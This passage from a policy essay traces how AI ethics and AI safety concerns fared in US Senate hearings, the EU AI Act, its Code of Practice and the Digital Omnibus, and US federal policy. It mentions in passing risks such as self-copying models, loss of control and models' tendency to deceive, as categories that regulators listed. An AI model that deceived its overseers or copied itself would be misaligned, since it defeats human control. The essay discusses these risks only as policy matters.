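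Matheny, the head of RAND, talked about national security and warned that AI could help people make new cyber weapons and pathogens "much more destructive than those found in nature". One of his eight recommendations was that the government consider tracking where the most powerful computing hardware goes and what its owners use it for.

Senators mostly treated AI ethics and AI safety as separate specialities. Gary Peters, the chairman, asked Venkatasubramanian how bias gets into a system. Maggie Hassan asked Matheny about threats to power grids and hospitals. When Jacky Rosen asked Venkatasubramanian about detecting malware, he passed the question to Matheny. For most of the 90-minute hearing, neither subject seemed to hinder discussion of the other.

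Peters's last question was about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly human abilities in all areas. Venkatasubramanian said AGI did not keep him up at night. He worried about people going to jail because of a software error, and thought more powerful systems would cause the same harms, "just supercharged". He said the committee should spend its time on rules for today's systems, which could be adjusted as the technology improved. Givens agreed that Congress had to get the basics right first. Matheny said he did not know how near AGI was, but that independent tests and control of the hardware supply would be useful either way.

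Venkatasubramanian's answer suits a hiring program better than the pathogen risks Matheny raised. But both men wanted outsiders to check AI systems, and a legislator could have required that in one bill with two sets of tests.

The only open dispute that morning was between the parties. Ron Johnson, standing in as the senior Republican, had wanted the psychologist Jordan Peterson to testify by video, but Peters insisted that witnesses attend in person and go through the usual interview. Johnson read out parts of Peterson's statement, on surveillance and deepfakes, and announced that no Republicans would attend, and none questioned the witnesses.

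### Licences for models that did not yet exist

The May hearing was much more famous because Altman was there. Thirteen senators came, several from outside the subcommittee that held it. Richard Blumenthal, the chairman, opened with a recording of a clone of his voice reading a speech written by ChatGPT. He then listed, in his own words, harms that had already happened, including housing discrimination, harassment of women and impersonation fraud. He called the loss of jobs his "biggest nightmare".

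In the Senate Judiciary Committee transcript *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), Blumenthal quoted Altman's earlier remark that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" and suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind. Altman replied with optimistic remarks about employment. Marcus, a psychologist and critic of the AI industry, said that jobs were surely not Altman's worst fear and that Altman still hadn't said what was. Altman then said he feared that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", and that this could happen in many ways. He did not mention extinction, though he signed the statement about it two weeks later.

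His written testimony, as reproduced in dig.watch's *Oversight of AI* (2023), was similarly practical. It had sections on privacy, children's safety, accuracy, disinformation and cybersecurity, all of which concerned products OpenAI was already selling.

Altman's main request was for a new agency that would license models above some level of capability and could revoke those licences. Senator Jon Ossoff asked how a law would define that level. Altman said a compute threshold would be easiest, though Congress would have to change it as training methods improved. He preferred to list dangerous abilities, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents.

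Mazie Hirono objected that the government didn't need a licensing scheme to make companies label AI-generated images. Altman agreed and said licences were for what models might do on the way to AGI, not for what they could do today. His answer supports Sarah Myers West's complaint that OpenAI asks for rules that leave out everything it already sells, but at the same hearing he also backed independent audits, labels for generated content and a right for users to keep their data out of training.

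Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy officer, wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. She wanted companies to have to assess high-risk uses and show how their systems performed in tests for bias. She also reminded senators that companies are already responsible for discrimination in lending or hiring, whether or not they use software to do it. Marcus wanted any system that would reach 100 million people to be reviewed before release, as new drugs are.

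Licensing appealed to senators of both parties. Lindsey Graham, a Republican, compared AI to nuclear power, where nobody can build a reactor without a licence, and said the threat of losing a licence would keep companies careful. Peter Welch, a Democrat, said Congress could never keep up with technology and needed an agency that could. Hirono thought Montgomery's approach too narrow, because the same tool can write a joke or help with election fraud.

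Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, opposed relying on an agency because, he said, agencies usually end up controlled by the industries they regulate. "Why don't we just let people sue you?" he asked. Marcus thought lawsuits would be too slow, but he also warned of regulatory capture, with rules so burdensome that only the biggest companies could comply. Blumenthal added that a new agency would be helpless against the companies without its own scientists. Senators therefore heard the main objection to licensing at the same hearing as the proposal, months before Politico reported on the Horizon fellows.

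Near the end of the hearing, Altman said that they had spent most of the time on current risks, and that this was appropriate. Marcus said they had "hardly talked at all about long-term risk". This counts against the displacement claim, because the head of the best-known AI company had the Senate's full attention and the discussion still focused on current risks. But discrimination had to compete with other current risks, and senators were mainly interested in fake election information, songs, local news, children and jobs. Alex Padilla asked how well the models worked in languages other than English, and Cory Booker briefly mentioned biased algorithms. Marsha Blackburn spent longer on whether OpenAI had trained a music program on Garth Brooks's songs.

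The length of the written submissions is a poor measure of their influence. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, which campaigns for AI rules based on human rights, submitted a report that fills more than 1,200 pages of the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, while the Future of Life Institute's memorandum fills three pages.

### Blumenthal's nightmares

On 25 July, eight weeks after the extinction statement was released, the same subcommittee heard from three people who had signed the statement: Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic; Bengio; and Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. The transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), has the same main title as the one from May.

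Blumenthal began by saying that the word he kept hearing from people in Connecticut and elsewhere was "scary". He would talk about curing diseases, but what held their attention was "the science fiction image of an intelligence device out of control". He praised the witnesses' written testimony as objective and based on facts, and said it reinforced these nightmares. He concluded that the country needed an agency that would fund countermeasures as well as make rules. He then listed rules he thought both parties supported: licences for high-risk development, outside testing, limits on AI in elections and nuclear warfare, and transparency.

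The best evidence for displacement in the three transcripts comes from Blumenthal. His opening remarks included housing discrimination and the harassment of women in May but not in July. By then his proposals had also moved towards the dangers that frightened people most.

The questions that followed fit the claim less well. Blumenthal first asked about the 2024 election. Amy Klobuchar asked about fraudsters who clone a grandchild's voice to get money. Hawley, a conservative Republican, questioned Amodei about Google's stake in Anthropic, then turned to Kenyan contractors who had screened violent and sexual material for OpenAI for an average of between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour. The panel he was questioning was worried about extinction, but exploitative labour was one of the problems that the "Stochastic Parrots" team had wanted regulators to concentrate on instead of imagined digital minds.

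All three witnesses mentioned bias or discrimination as an existing risk, but no senator asked them about it. Blackburn came closest when she told a story about the country singer Martina McBride, who had to refresh a Spotify playlist 13 times before it offered her a song by a woman.

Talk of extinction probably didn't crowd out discrimination at the May hearing, which barely touched on extinction and didn't spend much time on discrimination either. The choice of witnesses explains more. The March hearing discussed discrimination at length, and two of its three witnesses specialised in automated decisions that harm people. If AI safety displaced other topics at hearings, it was probably because its advocates took seats on the panels, but the transcripts don't show who recommended the witnesses.

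The July witnesses' proposals were less one-sided than their fears. Amodei said that Anthropic had spent six months studying biological weapons with outside experts. He said current models could fill in some of the steps that are hard to learn from books or Google, though incompletely and unreliably, and he expected that within two or three years they might fill in all of them. He wanted every new model to pass tests before release, some of them run by outsiders and government specialists. The testing system could start with one danger and later cover others, from misinformation to models that copy themselves. He did not mind whether a new or existing agency ran it, but warned that the science of testing was so immature that regulation might become "a rubber stamp".

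Bengio asked for licences and for public research into defences against rogue AI. He thought good regulation might make a rogue AI about 100 times less likely, but didn't explain how he reached that figure. Russell wanted the government to take any system off the market if it broke certain rules, and to keep it off until the developer could show that it would never do so again. His examples were defaming a real person and helping terrorists to build biological weapons, so the same power of recall would apply to both a present harm and a catastrophic risk.

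Blumenthal also seems to have changed his mind about releasing models openly, an issue on which the two communities' interests can conflict. In March, when Matheny advised caution, Blumenthal answered that open release was one way to get transparency, according to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee. By July he and Hawley had written to Meta about the risks of its LLaMA model. He still saw advantages in openness, but he described how people had adapted an open image generator to make sexual pictures without consent. This harm, which had already happened, helped make the case for a restriction that AI safety researchers wanted.

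### The later panels

In November 2023, Peters's committee heard from three witnesses, none of whom came from AI safety. Vallor, a philosopher at Edinburgh, described AI systems as mirrors of the human data they learn from, liable to project old patterns into the future. Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, argued that companies were building AI to replace and monitor workers when it could make them more productive, and he wanted government to change that direction. The third witness, Hu, was a law professor. Senators were still inviting people with other concerns four months after Blumenthal spoke of nightmares.

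The September 2024 panel mixed the ethics and safety communities the most. Toner had been on the OpenAI board that briefly dismissed Altman, Saunders had worked on safety at OpenAI, and Harris had worked at Meta. Mitchell had co-written "Stochastic Parrots" and had called ignoring active harms a privilege. Saunders told senators that companies might build AGI in as little as three years, and that for long periods hundreds of OpenAI engineers could have stolen its most advanced models. The witnesses had different priorities, but all of them had worked at or helped oversee large AI companies and didn't trust them to regulate themselves.

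That gave them a shared reason to protect employees who report dangers. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bipartisan bill to do so in May 2025. A whistleblower law doesn't require Congress to decide whether bias or extinction matters more, which may be why people who disagreed about that could support it.

### Nine closed meetings and a roadmap

Much of the Senate's discussion of AI in the autumn of 2023 has no public transcript. Between September and December, Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, and three colleagues held nine closed AI Insight Forums. The public got participants' written statements but not their exchanges with senators. Altman, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg attended the first, along with Deborah Raji and leaders of unions and civil rights groups. A later forum dealt with "high impact" uses such as hiring and housing, and another had "doomsday scenarios" in its title. The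 ethics and safety communities both got time on the agenda, so the more common complaint was about the companies. Hawley objected to senators taking private advice from the heads of technology monopolies.

The four organising senators published their roadmap for AI policy in May 2024. Its most concrete figure was for spending of at least $32 billion a year on AI research and development outside defence. On risk, it mostly asked committees to look for gaps in how existing law applied to AI and to consider when a model should need evaluation before release. It did not recommend licences, although three of the four senators had each had a Horizon fellow in their office.

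Civil society groups, including the AI Now Institute, responded with a "shadow report", *Put the Public in the Driver's Seat*. They argued that the forums had given industry too much influence, and that Congress needed enforceable rules on civil rights, labour, privacy and competition more than another list of topics. This fits the outside-politics claim better than the displacement claim. If the doomsday forum had displaced the others, the roadmap should have contained strong measures against catastrophe. Instead, it offered funding to AI companies and researchers, and proposed further study of both kinds of risk.

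### What happened to the two requests

Licensing got as far as a written framework, which Blumenthal and Hawley published in September 2023. An independent body would license both advanced general-purpose models and systems for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. The framework would also let people sue, which was Hawley's preferred remedy. The licensing plan closely resembled what witnesses had asked for in May and July, and it is the clearest case of testimony turning into a proposal. But RAND's Jeff Alstott had shared his licensing proposal with congressional staff by April, so the hearings may have given senators a public occasion to take up an idea that some of their aides already knew.

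Altman later abandoned the idea. In May 2025 he told the Senate Commerce Committee, now under Republican control, that requiring government approval before companies released powerful AI would be "disastrous". The hearing was about how to win the AI race against China, and he testified alongside executives from Microsoft, the chip maker AMD and the data-centre company CoreWeave. Nobody from either community was on the panel. Blumenthal and Hawley persisted, and that September they introduced a bill to make developers of the most advanced models submit them to a federal testing programme before release, a proposal closer to Amodei's request than to Altman's.

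The request for discrimination tests started from a stronger position because a bill already existed. In March 2023, Givens had recommended the Algorithmic Accountability Act as a model for making companies assess high-risk systems. The bill did not depend on a prediction about AGI or a new theory of harm, and a large company had endorsed the basic idea under oath. Its sponsors, including Booker, reintroduced it in September 2023, but neither chamber passed it. It is hard to blame AI safety for the bill's failure, because it had also failed in earlier sessions, before ChatGPT made extinction a subject for Senate hearings.

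President Biden's executive order of October 2023 took up parts of both requests. Congress had passed no general AI law by late 2026, but it did pass the Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025. The act made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including deepfakes, and required platforms to remove them. Klobuchar, who had spent much of the 2023 hearings asking about fakes, was one of its two lead sponsors.

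In September 2025 Hawley called parents to testify. Two had teenage sons who died by suicide after long conversations with chatbots. The parents belonged to neither the AI ethics nor the AI safety community, and they described what had happened in their own homes. The following month Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill to ban AI companions for children.

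## Which risks entered European Union law

In 2024, the European Union adopted the AI Act, a general AI law of the kind that the US Congress had only discussed. The Act covers people who use AI to rank job applicants or assess suspects, and developers of the most powerful models. The rules on uses grew out of a set of ethics guidelines. The rules on models came later, and both the AI ethics and AI safety communities asked for them.

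### Metzinger's red lines

In 2018 the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, appointed 52 experts from companies, universities and campaign groups to write ethics guidelines for AI. The group's guidelines, published in April 2019, set seven voluntary requirements: human oversight, technical robustness and safety, privacy, transparency, non-discrimination and fairness, social and environmental well-being, and accountability. Most of these terms were common in AI ethics. The guidelines mentioned superintelligence in a footnote, as a long-term concern for some people that many others thought unrealistic.

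Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher in the group, called the result "ethics washing" in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel*. He had worked on a list of red lines, uses of AI that Europe should never allow. It included lethal autonomous weapons, state scoring of citizens and, in principle, AI that people can no longer understand or control. He wrote that the group's chairman, a former president of Nokia, asked him to take out the word "non-negotiable". Industry members then insisted on removing the phrase "red lines", and the published text used "critical concerns" instead.

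Metzinger's list included concerns from both the AI ethics and AI safety communities, and the EU treated them differently. Two years later, it proposed a ban on state scoring of citizens. The AI Act exempts military systems, so it does not cover autonomous weapons. The EU did not ban uncontrollable AI, but it now expects developers of the most powerful models to assess the risk of losing control of them. According to Metzinger, the opposition in 2019 to firm rules on either community's concerns came from industry.

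In *Talking Past Each Other?*, Evers compared how the Commission, Google and Microsoft wrote about ethical AI between 2017 and mid-2023. While the rules were voluntary, all three treated ethics largely as a technical problem that better products could fix. They disagreed openly once the Commission planned a binding law. Evers looked at only two companies and accepts that the disagreement may have had other causes, but the timing fits Metzinger's account.

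### Five texts

The Commission proposed the law in April 2021. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, and the elected Parliament both had to approve it, and each then took its own position. The table shows what each text added.

| Text | Rules on uses | Rules on general-purpose models | New vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ethics guidelines, April 2019** | Seven voluntary requirements | None | "Trustworthy AI" |
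| **Commission proposal, April 2021** | Four bans and eight high-risk areas | None | "High-risk", "conformity assessment" |
| **Council position, December 2022** | Ban on social scoring extended to companies; exemption for systems with a minor role in decisions | Some high-risk duties, with details to follow | "General purpose AI system" |
| **Parliament position, June 2023** | Many more bans, including all live facial recognition in public places; fundamental-rights assessments | Duties on every foundation model | "Foundation model" |
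| **AI Act, 2024** | Eight bans; rights assessments by some users | Documentation for most models, safety duties for the most powerful | "Systemic risk", "high-impact capabilities" |

The 2021 proposal turned the concerns of AI ethics into something like product safety law. A company selling a hiring program would have to check its data for bias, keep records and let a human overrule the program. The final Act kept the proposal's dry language. In *Unleashing Innovation, Leashing Responsibility*, Nizza (2025) counts the Act's words and finds that terms such as "provider", "compliance" and "conformity" are among the most prominent.

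Lake's master's thesis at Leiden, *What Survives Legalisation?* (2026), compared responses to the Commission's 2020 consultation with the final Act. Ideas expressed as a duty or a form of oversight were more visible in the law than broad ethical claims or visions of Europe's future. Lake thinks the demands of legal drafting explain this better than lobbying does, though a comparison of texts can't rule lobbying out. If Lake is right, AI ethics had an advantage in 2021 because its researchers had spent years documenting particular uses, such as bail decisions and facial recognition, which a drafter could list. Nobody had yet worked out what a legal duty to prevent the loss of control of AI would require.

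### The Act's two layers

The Act's first layer regulates AI by how it is used. It bans some uses outright, including social scoring, scraping the internet for faces to build recognition databases, and inferring employees' emotions at work except for medical or safety reasons. It also bans predicting that someone will commit a crime based solely on a profile of their personality. A program like COMPAS, which also draws on a defendant's record, would probably count as high-risk instead. Its developer would have to test it and document how it works, so Northpointe would find it hard to keep COMPAS's workings secret, at least from regulators.

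Some organisations must also assess how a high-risk system will affect fundamental rights before they use it. These assessments come directly from the AI ethics agenda, and rights groups had campaigned for them since 2021. The requirement applies mainly to public bodies, companies providing public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance, so an ordinary private employer doesn't have to do an assessment.

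The second layer applies to models, however they are used. Most developers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and summarise their training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, including by attacking them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reprints the legal definition of a systemic risk. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models and have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because they could harm public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

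High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A developer can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below that threshold. It might want to do so for a model like R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* (Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, 2025) notes that R1 rivalled some of the most advanced models but fell below the threshold, judging by its maker's statements.

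The Act never mentions human extinction, but it uses some of AI safety's vocabulary. Recital 110, one of the explanatory passages before the legal articles, lists chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, models that copy themselves, and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". It also lists harmful bias, discrimination and threats to privacy. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues, including Caroli, who worked on the Act as a parliamentary adviser, trace nearly all of the recital to the Hiroshima code of conduct, which the G7 countries agreed in 2023. The most recognisable AI safety language in the law therefore seems to have come from diplomats as much as from campaigners.

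### Who asked for the second layer

In its August 2021 response to the Commission's proposal, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) asked for rules on general-purpose systems. The proposal sorted systems by purpose, so a model with no particular purpose could escape regulation. FLI later argued that if the rules exempted the developers of large models, the smaller European companies that built products on those models would bear the cost of compliance.

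In April 2023 the AI Now Institute published a statement in which more than 50 experts and organisations also called for the AI Act to cover general-purpose AI. Timnit Gebru signed it two weeks after criticising FLI's pause letter. The signatories argued that developers make choices about data and labour long before anyone uses a model, so regulating only the final product would be too late. They also objected to letting developers escape responsibility with a legal disclaimer. The Council's text would have allowed something similar, because a company could avoid the duties by excluding all high-risk uses in its instructions.

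The AI ethics and AI safety communities both argued that the law should cover general-purpose models, in the same year that they were publicly accusing each other of misdirecting lawmakers. But they wanted slightly different laws. AI Now's group asked for a broad definition of general-purpose AI and warned that narrow tests could become a box-ticking exercise. A rule for a few very large models suits people who fear what the next model might be able to do, but it is less useful to people worried about every model trained on racist text.

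Equinet and ENNHRI (2023), the European networks of equality bodies and human rights institutions, told negotiators that foundation models had "proven potential for systemic harm" to equality and fundamental rights. They worried that the planned AI Office, the part of the Commission that would supervise the models, had no expertise in enforcing those rights. They wanted the Office to be required to notify and cooperate with the national bodies that had this expertise.

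The influence of either campaign is harder to judge. Governments had started drafting provisions on general-purpose AI in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT, and ChatGPT would have made the subject hard to avoid even without the campaigns. But in April 2023 twelve members of Parliament working on the Act, including both lead negotiators, responded to the pause letter. They rejected its more alarmist statements but agreed that powerful AI needed more political attention, and they promised rules for it within the Act. Two months later Parliament voted for duties on every foundation model, covering risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. That wording would have satisfied much of AI Now's coalition as well as FLI.

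### The fight of late 2023

The strongest opposition came from companies and governments. In 2022 OpenAI told EU officials that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, according to documents TIME later obtained. In May 2023, eight days after asking the US Senate to require licences for powerful AI models, Sam Altman said that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the Act. He withdrew the threat within days. At the end of June, more than 150 executives of companies including Airbus, Renault and Siemens signed an open letter saying that Parliament's rules on foundation models would damage Europe's competitiveness.

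In November, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models, and the negotiations nearly failed. They proposed codes of conduct instead, at first without penalties, and argued that the risk lay in how people applied AI rather than in the technology. The French start-up Mistral and the German company Aleph Alpha both wanted the rules on models dropped or loosened. Mistral's advisers included a former French digital minister.

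There is no sign that attacks from AI ethics weakened the rules. If the obstruction claim held in Europe, this is where the evidence would be expected, because the three governments' argument resembled one that critics of AI safety often make, that regulators should look at real uses and not at speculation about powerful models. But the governments' own case was about innovation, AI Now and the equality bodies wanted the models covered, and FLI campaigned against the governments' plan.

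The compromise, reached on 8 December, kept binding duties but reserved most of them for models with systemic risk. AI ethics lost more from this than AI safety did. Parliament's text would have required the developer of any foundation model to reduce foreseeable risks to fundamental rights, but the Act requires this only of developers of the most powerful models. The duty was narrowed because three governments wanted to protect their companies, which is what we would expect if the outside-politics claim were true.

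Parliament also gave up its proposed complete ban on live facial recognition in public places, and police may use the technology for purposes such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack. Governments would probably have insisted on these exceptions even without the dispute over foundation models, which took up much of the final negotiations. The Commission's 2021 proposal already contained similar exceptions, and governments had defended them ever since.

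The final AI Act contains more duties of both kinds than the 2021 proposal. It has eight bans instead of four, and it adds fundamental rights impact assessments and rules for general-purpose AI models. This is good evidence for the modest claim that the two agendas can coexist, but it doesn't prove that AI safety helped, since rights groups had been asking for more bans long before the extinction debate took off.

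### Large-scale discrimination in the Code of Practice

The Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess systemic risks, but it does not settle which risks those are. The Commission left that largely to a Code of Practice. Independent experts, with Yoshua Bengio as one of the chairs, wrote the Code with comments from about 1,000 participants. Its list of risks matters because signing the Code, though voluntary, is a convenient way for companies to show that they are meeting their legal duties.

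Large-scale discrimination was on the mandatory list in the first draft, which the European Commission published in November 2024. The experts kept it there in December and took it off in March 2025. The table shows the status of this and the other main risks in each draft.

| Risk | First draft, Nov 2024 | Second draft, Dec 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final Code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
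| **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons** | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| **Cyberattacks** | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| **Loss of control** | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| **Manipulation** | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| **Automated AI research** | Mandatory | Part of loss of control | No separate entry | No separate entry |
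| **Large-scale discrimination** | Mandatory | Mandatory | Optional | Developer decides whether it is systemic |
| **Sexual images of children or without consent** | Open question | For consideration | Optional | Developer decides whether it is systemic |

Under the third draft, developers had to consider an optional risk, such as discrimination, if it was reasonably foreseeable. They had to assess it fully only if they judged it specific to high-impact capabilities. For each mandatory risk, they had to define levels of severity, including one they would treat as unacceptable. Outside assessors would then check the developers' work, but only on the risks the developers had selected.

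The Brussels office of the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), whose head had testified to the Senate about Michigan's benefits system, led the criticism. CDT (2024) had argued that even the first draft, which included discrimination, favored "theoretical safety risks of unclear likelihood" over risks to rights that were backed by evidence. This is almost exactly the displacement claim. When the third draft appeared, CDT and other groups wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, in *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025). They objected that the draft downgraded fundamental rights and protections against sexual abuse images.

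The Act's lead negotiators also wrote to Virkkunen, arguing that a risk can be systemic because huge numbers of people use a model, even if the risk has nothing to do with the model's most advanced abilities. CAIDP, the human rights campaign group that had sent the Senate its 1,200-page report, thought the draft departed from the spirit of the Act. Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly released models, raised the concern in its comments, *EU AI Act*, that the drafters had defined risks without an established scientific consensus.

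The drafters did not deny that discrimination was serious, but they answered that risks like it were "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws", such as those on data protection and online platforms. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) replies in detail, objecting mainly that those rules often don't apply to the model.

A small company that uses a large model to build a program to rank job applicants must look for bias, because the program is high-risk. But the company's duty to reduce risks covers only those it can address by changing its own program or giving users better information. It can't retrain another developer's model, and the third draft did not require that developer to tell the company what had been done to detect bias in the training data. If the company instead builds a program that helps applicants rewrite their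 CVs, the Act may not treat it as high-risk. The EU's law on online platforms also requires assessments of risks to rights, but only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million users a month in the EU, so that duty would not apply to the company.

CDT also disputed the drafters' reading of the facts. It cited research in which larger language models understood African-American English better than smaller ones did but were more prejudiced against its speakers. If that result holds generally, some discrimination gets worse as models become more capable, and would meet even a strict version of the definition.

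The drafters' legal argument was plausible, because the definition requires a risk to be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" and much discrimination by AI needs no advanced ability. COMPAS, for example, used a questionnaire. But the definition also names fundamental rights, which would be odd if risks to them hardly ever counted. The drafters also seem to have applied the test unevenly. In December they had described discrimination as the result of a model's "propensities", meaning its tendencies rather than its abilities. They described loss of control partly in the same way, giving a tendency to deceive as an example, yet loss of control stayed on the list.

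Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues blame "pressure from corporate interests". They report that a participant at a workshop for civil society groups that month described a need to reduce the burden on companies so that Europe would not miss out on innovation. Because the Code was voluntary, companies could credibly threaten not to sign it. Several large developers had said they would not sign the previous version, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's *AI Act's new GPAI code out finally*.

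This episode is the closest Europe comes to displacement, although the drafters did not add a catastrophic risk when they dropped discrimination, as displacement would lead one to expect. They were shortening the list, from six risks to five to four, and automated AI research had already lost its separate entry. Still, discrimination was the only risk they moved off the mandatory list entirely. When companies wanted a shorter Code, the drafters kept the risks that worry AI safety researchers and gave up the one that most concerns AI ethics. Bengio's role does not clearly explain this choice, because the same chairs had originally put discrimination on the list. The critics also quoted Bengio's International AI Safety Report in their favour because it covers bias and privacy, which is hard to reconcile with Roytburg and Miller's claim that the report largely neglected bias.

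The final Code moved slightly back towards the critics' position. It commits signatories to "a structured process" for identifying systemic risks, which must cover fundamental rights, including non-discrimination (reproduced in Zacherl, 2025, *Code of Practice*). Only the four listed risks automatically count as systemic, so each developer decides whether discrimination does. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed, Meta refused, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

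Discrimination was removed only from a list in voluntary guidance, though, not from the law. The law's definition of systemic risk still covers fundamental rights, so the AI Office could tell a developer that its assessment was inadequate because it ignored bias. The Office is less likely to do so while its own Code lets developers decide for themselves whether bias needs assessing.

### The Digital Omnibus

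The drafters' answer depended on the rest of the Act being in force. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to delay the part that mattered most, the high-risk duties. Its Digital Omnibus on AI, the first set of amendments to the Act, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Most of the high-risk duties had been due to start six days later.

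The final text of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) delays duties on high-risk uses such as hiring, credit and policing by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. Duties on AI built into regulated products such as medical devices start on 2 August 2028. The delay also covers the fundamental-rights assessments. The official reason is that technical standards and national regulators were not ready, so companies would have had to obey rules without knowing exactly how.

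The Omnibus leaves the duties on models almost unchanged. It keeps the 10²⁵ threshold, the definition of systemic risk, and the duties to test models and report incidents. It changes one paragraph on codes of practice, so the Commission now publishes an assessment of a code instead of approving it through a formal legal act. The duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

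Under the Omnibus, the AI Office also now supervises many systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, which could include a hiring program. Equinet and ENNHRI's worry about the Office's lack of equality expertise therefore matters more than it did in 2023. The Omnibus also lets developers and users of any AI system process sensitive data, such as a person's ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. The makers of high-risk systems already had this permission. The change should make audits like *Gender Shades* easier, but nobody outside the high-risk category has to carry one out.

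One present harm did much better, because the Omnibus bans AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or sexual abuse images of children. The ban covers systems designed for this purpose and general ones that can easily produce such images and lack reasonable safeguards. A year earlier, the Code's drafters had left these images to developers' judgement. They are now the subject of two of the Act's ten prohibitions, and companies had until 2 December 2026 to comply. Michael McNamara, one of the two members who steered the bill through the European Parliament, said in its *AI Act* press release that he was proud Parliament had "fought for the ban".

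Duties on discrimination were delayed while duties on catastrophic risk went ahead. The Commission and Arba Kokalari, McNamara's counterpart, gave economic reasons for the delay, and neither suggested that Europe should worry about extinction instead. In *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026), the Commission presented the Omnibus as part of a plan to "boost Europe's competitiveness". Kokalari told entrepreneurs that Parliament was "pressing the pause button on the AI Act" and cutting red tape.

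That supports only the weaker version of the outside-politics claim. If competitiveness had decided everything, the duties on models should have gone too, since American developers and several European governments had disliked them from the start. Those duties probably survived because they affect a handful of companies, while the high-risk rules reach banks, employers, schools and manufacturers across the continent. California's AB 2930 had run into the same problem of broad reach. The sexual imagery ban had few respectable opponents and passed within months of being proposed.

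Until December 2027, a company whose model might help someone make a pathogen is accountable to the AI Office, while an employer whose hiring program rejects women is subject only to European discrimination and data protection laws that predate the AI Act.

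## Which risks entered US federal policy

Between October 2022 and March 2024, while Congress was holding hearings, President Biden's administration published a statement of rights, a technical framework, a set of company promises, an executive order and rules for federal agencies. Congress had asked for the framework but had not voted on the contents of any of the five, so a new president could undo most of them without Congress.

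| Text | Who had to comply | Discrimination and rights | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, October 2022** | Nobody | The main subject | Not covered |
| **NIST risk framework, January 2023** | Nobody | Fairness is one of seven qualities of trustworthy AI | A brief mention |
| **Company commitments, July 2023** | Seven companies, by promise | Research on bias, tests for discrimination | Tests for biological and cyber dangers and for self-copying |
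| **Executive Order 14110, October 2023** | Federal agencies and developers of the largest models | Studies and guidance on courts, housing and hiring | Compulsory reports to the government |
| **Budget-office memo, March 2024** | Federal agencies | Safeguards for "rights-impacting" uses | Not covered |

### From the Blueprint to the company promises

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy launched the Blueprint with the article *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022), which begins with documented harms in health care, hiring and credit. The Blueprint promised people five things: safe and effective systems, protection from algorithmic discrimination, privacy, an explanation when a system affects them, and a human alternative. "Safe" had its everyday meaning. Axios' *White House's AI "Bill of Rights" enters crowded field* (2022) includes the example of a hospital program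 for predicting sepsis that gave so many false alarms that staff suffered "alert fatigue".

The Blueprint's definition of algorithmic discrimination became important later. Its web page, preserved by OSTP (2025), says the term covers "unjustified different treatment or impacts" that disfavour people because of their race, sex, age, disability or another protected trait. Because the definition included impacts, a hiring program could discriminate even if nobody intended it to and it had no data on which applicants were women.

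The Blueprint was not binding. The Nexus of Privacy's *White House Releases a "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights"* collected reactions from civil rights groups, most of them favorable. ReNika Moore of the American Civil Liberties Union called the principles an important step but wanted no loopholes. The Electronic Privacy Information Center wanted the government to make its own systems meet the Blueprint's goals, and the Office of Management and Budget tried to do this 17 months later.

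The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that writes technical standards, published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It is a voluntary guide to finding, measuring and managing the risks of any AI system. The framework describes a trustworthy system as reliable, safe, secure, accountable, explainable, protective of privacy, and fair, "with harmful bias managed". It also advises organisations to safely stop developing or using a system when "catastrophic risks are present", but gives little detail about what those risks might be.

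Catastrophic risk became a separate subject of federal policy that summer. In July, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI promised the White House that they would test new models before release, including with outside experts. The tests would cover biological, chemical and radiological dangers, hacking, models' ability to copy themselves, and "societal risks, such as bias and discrimination". The companies also promised to protect their models from theft and to research bias and privacy. The testing promises applied only to models more powerful than those already on the market, so they did not cover GPT-4.

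### Two agendas in one order

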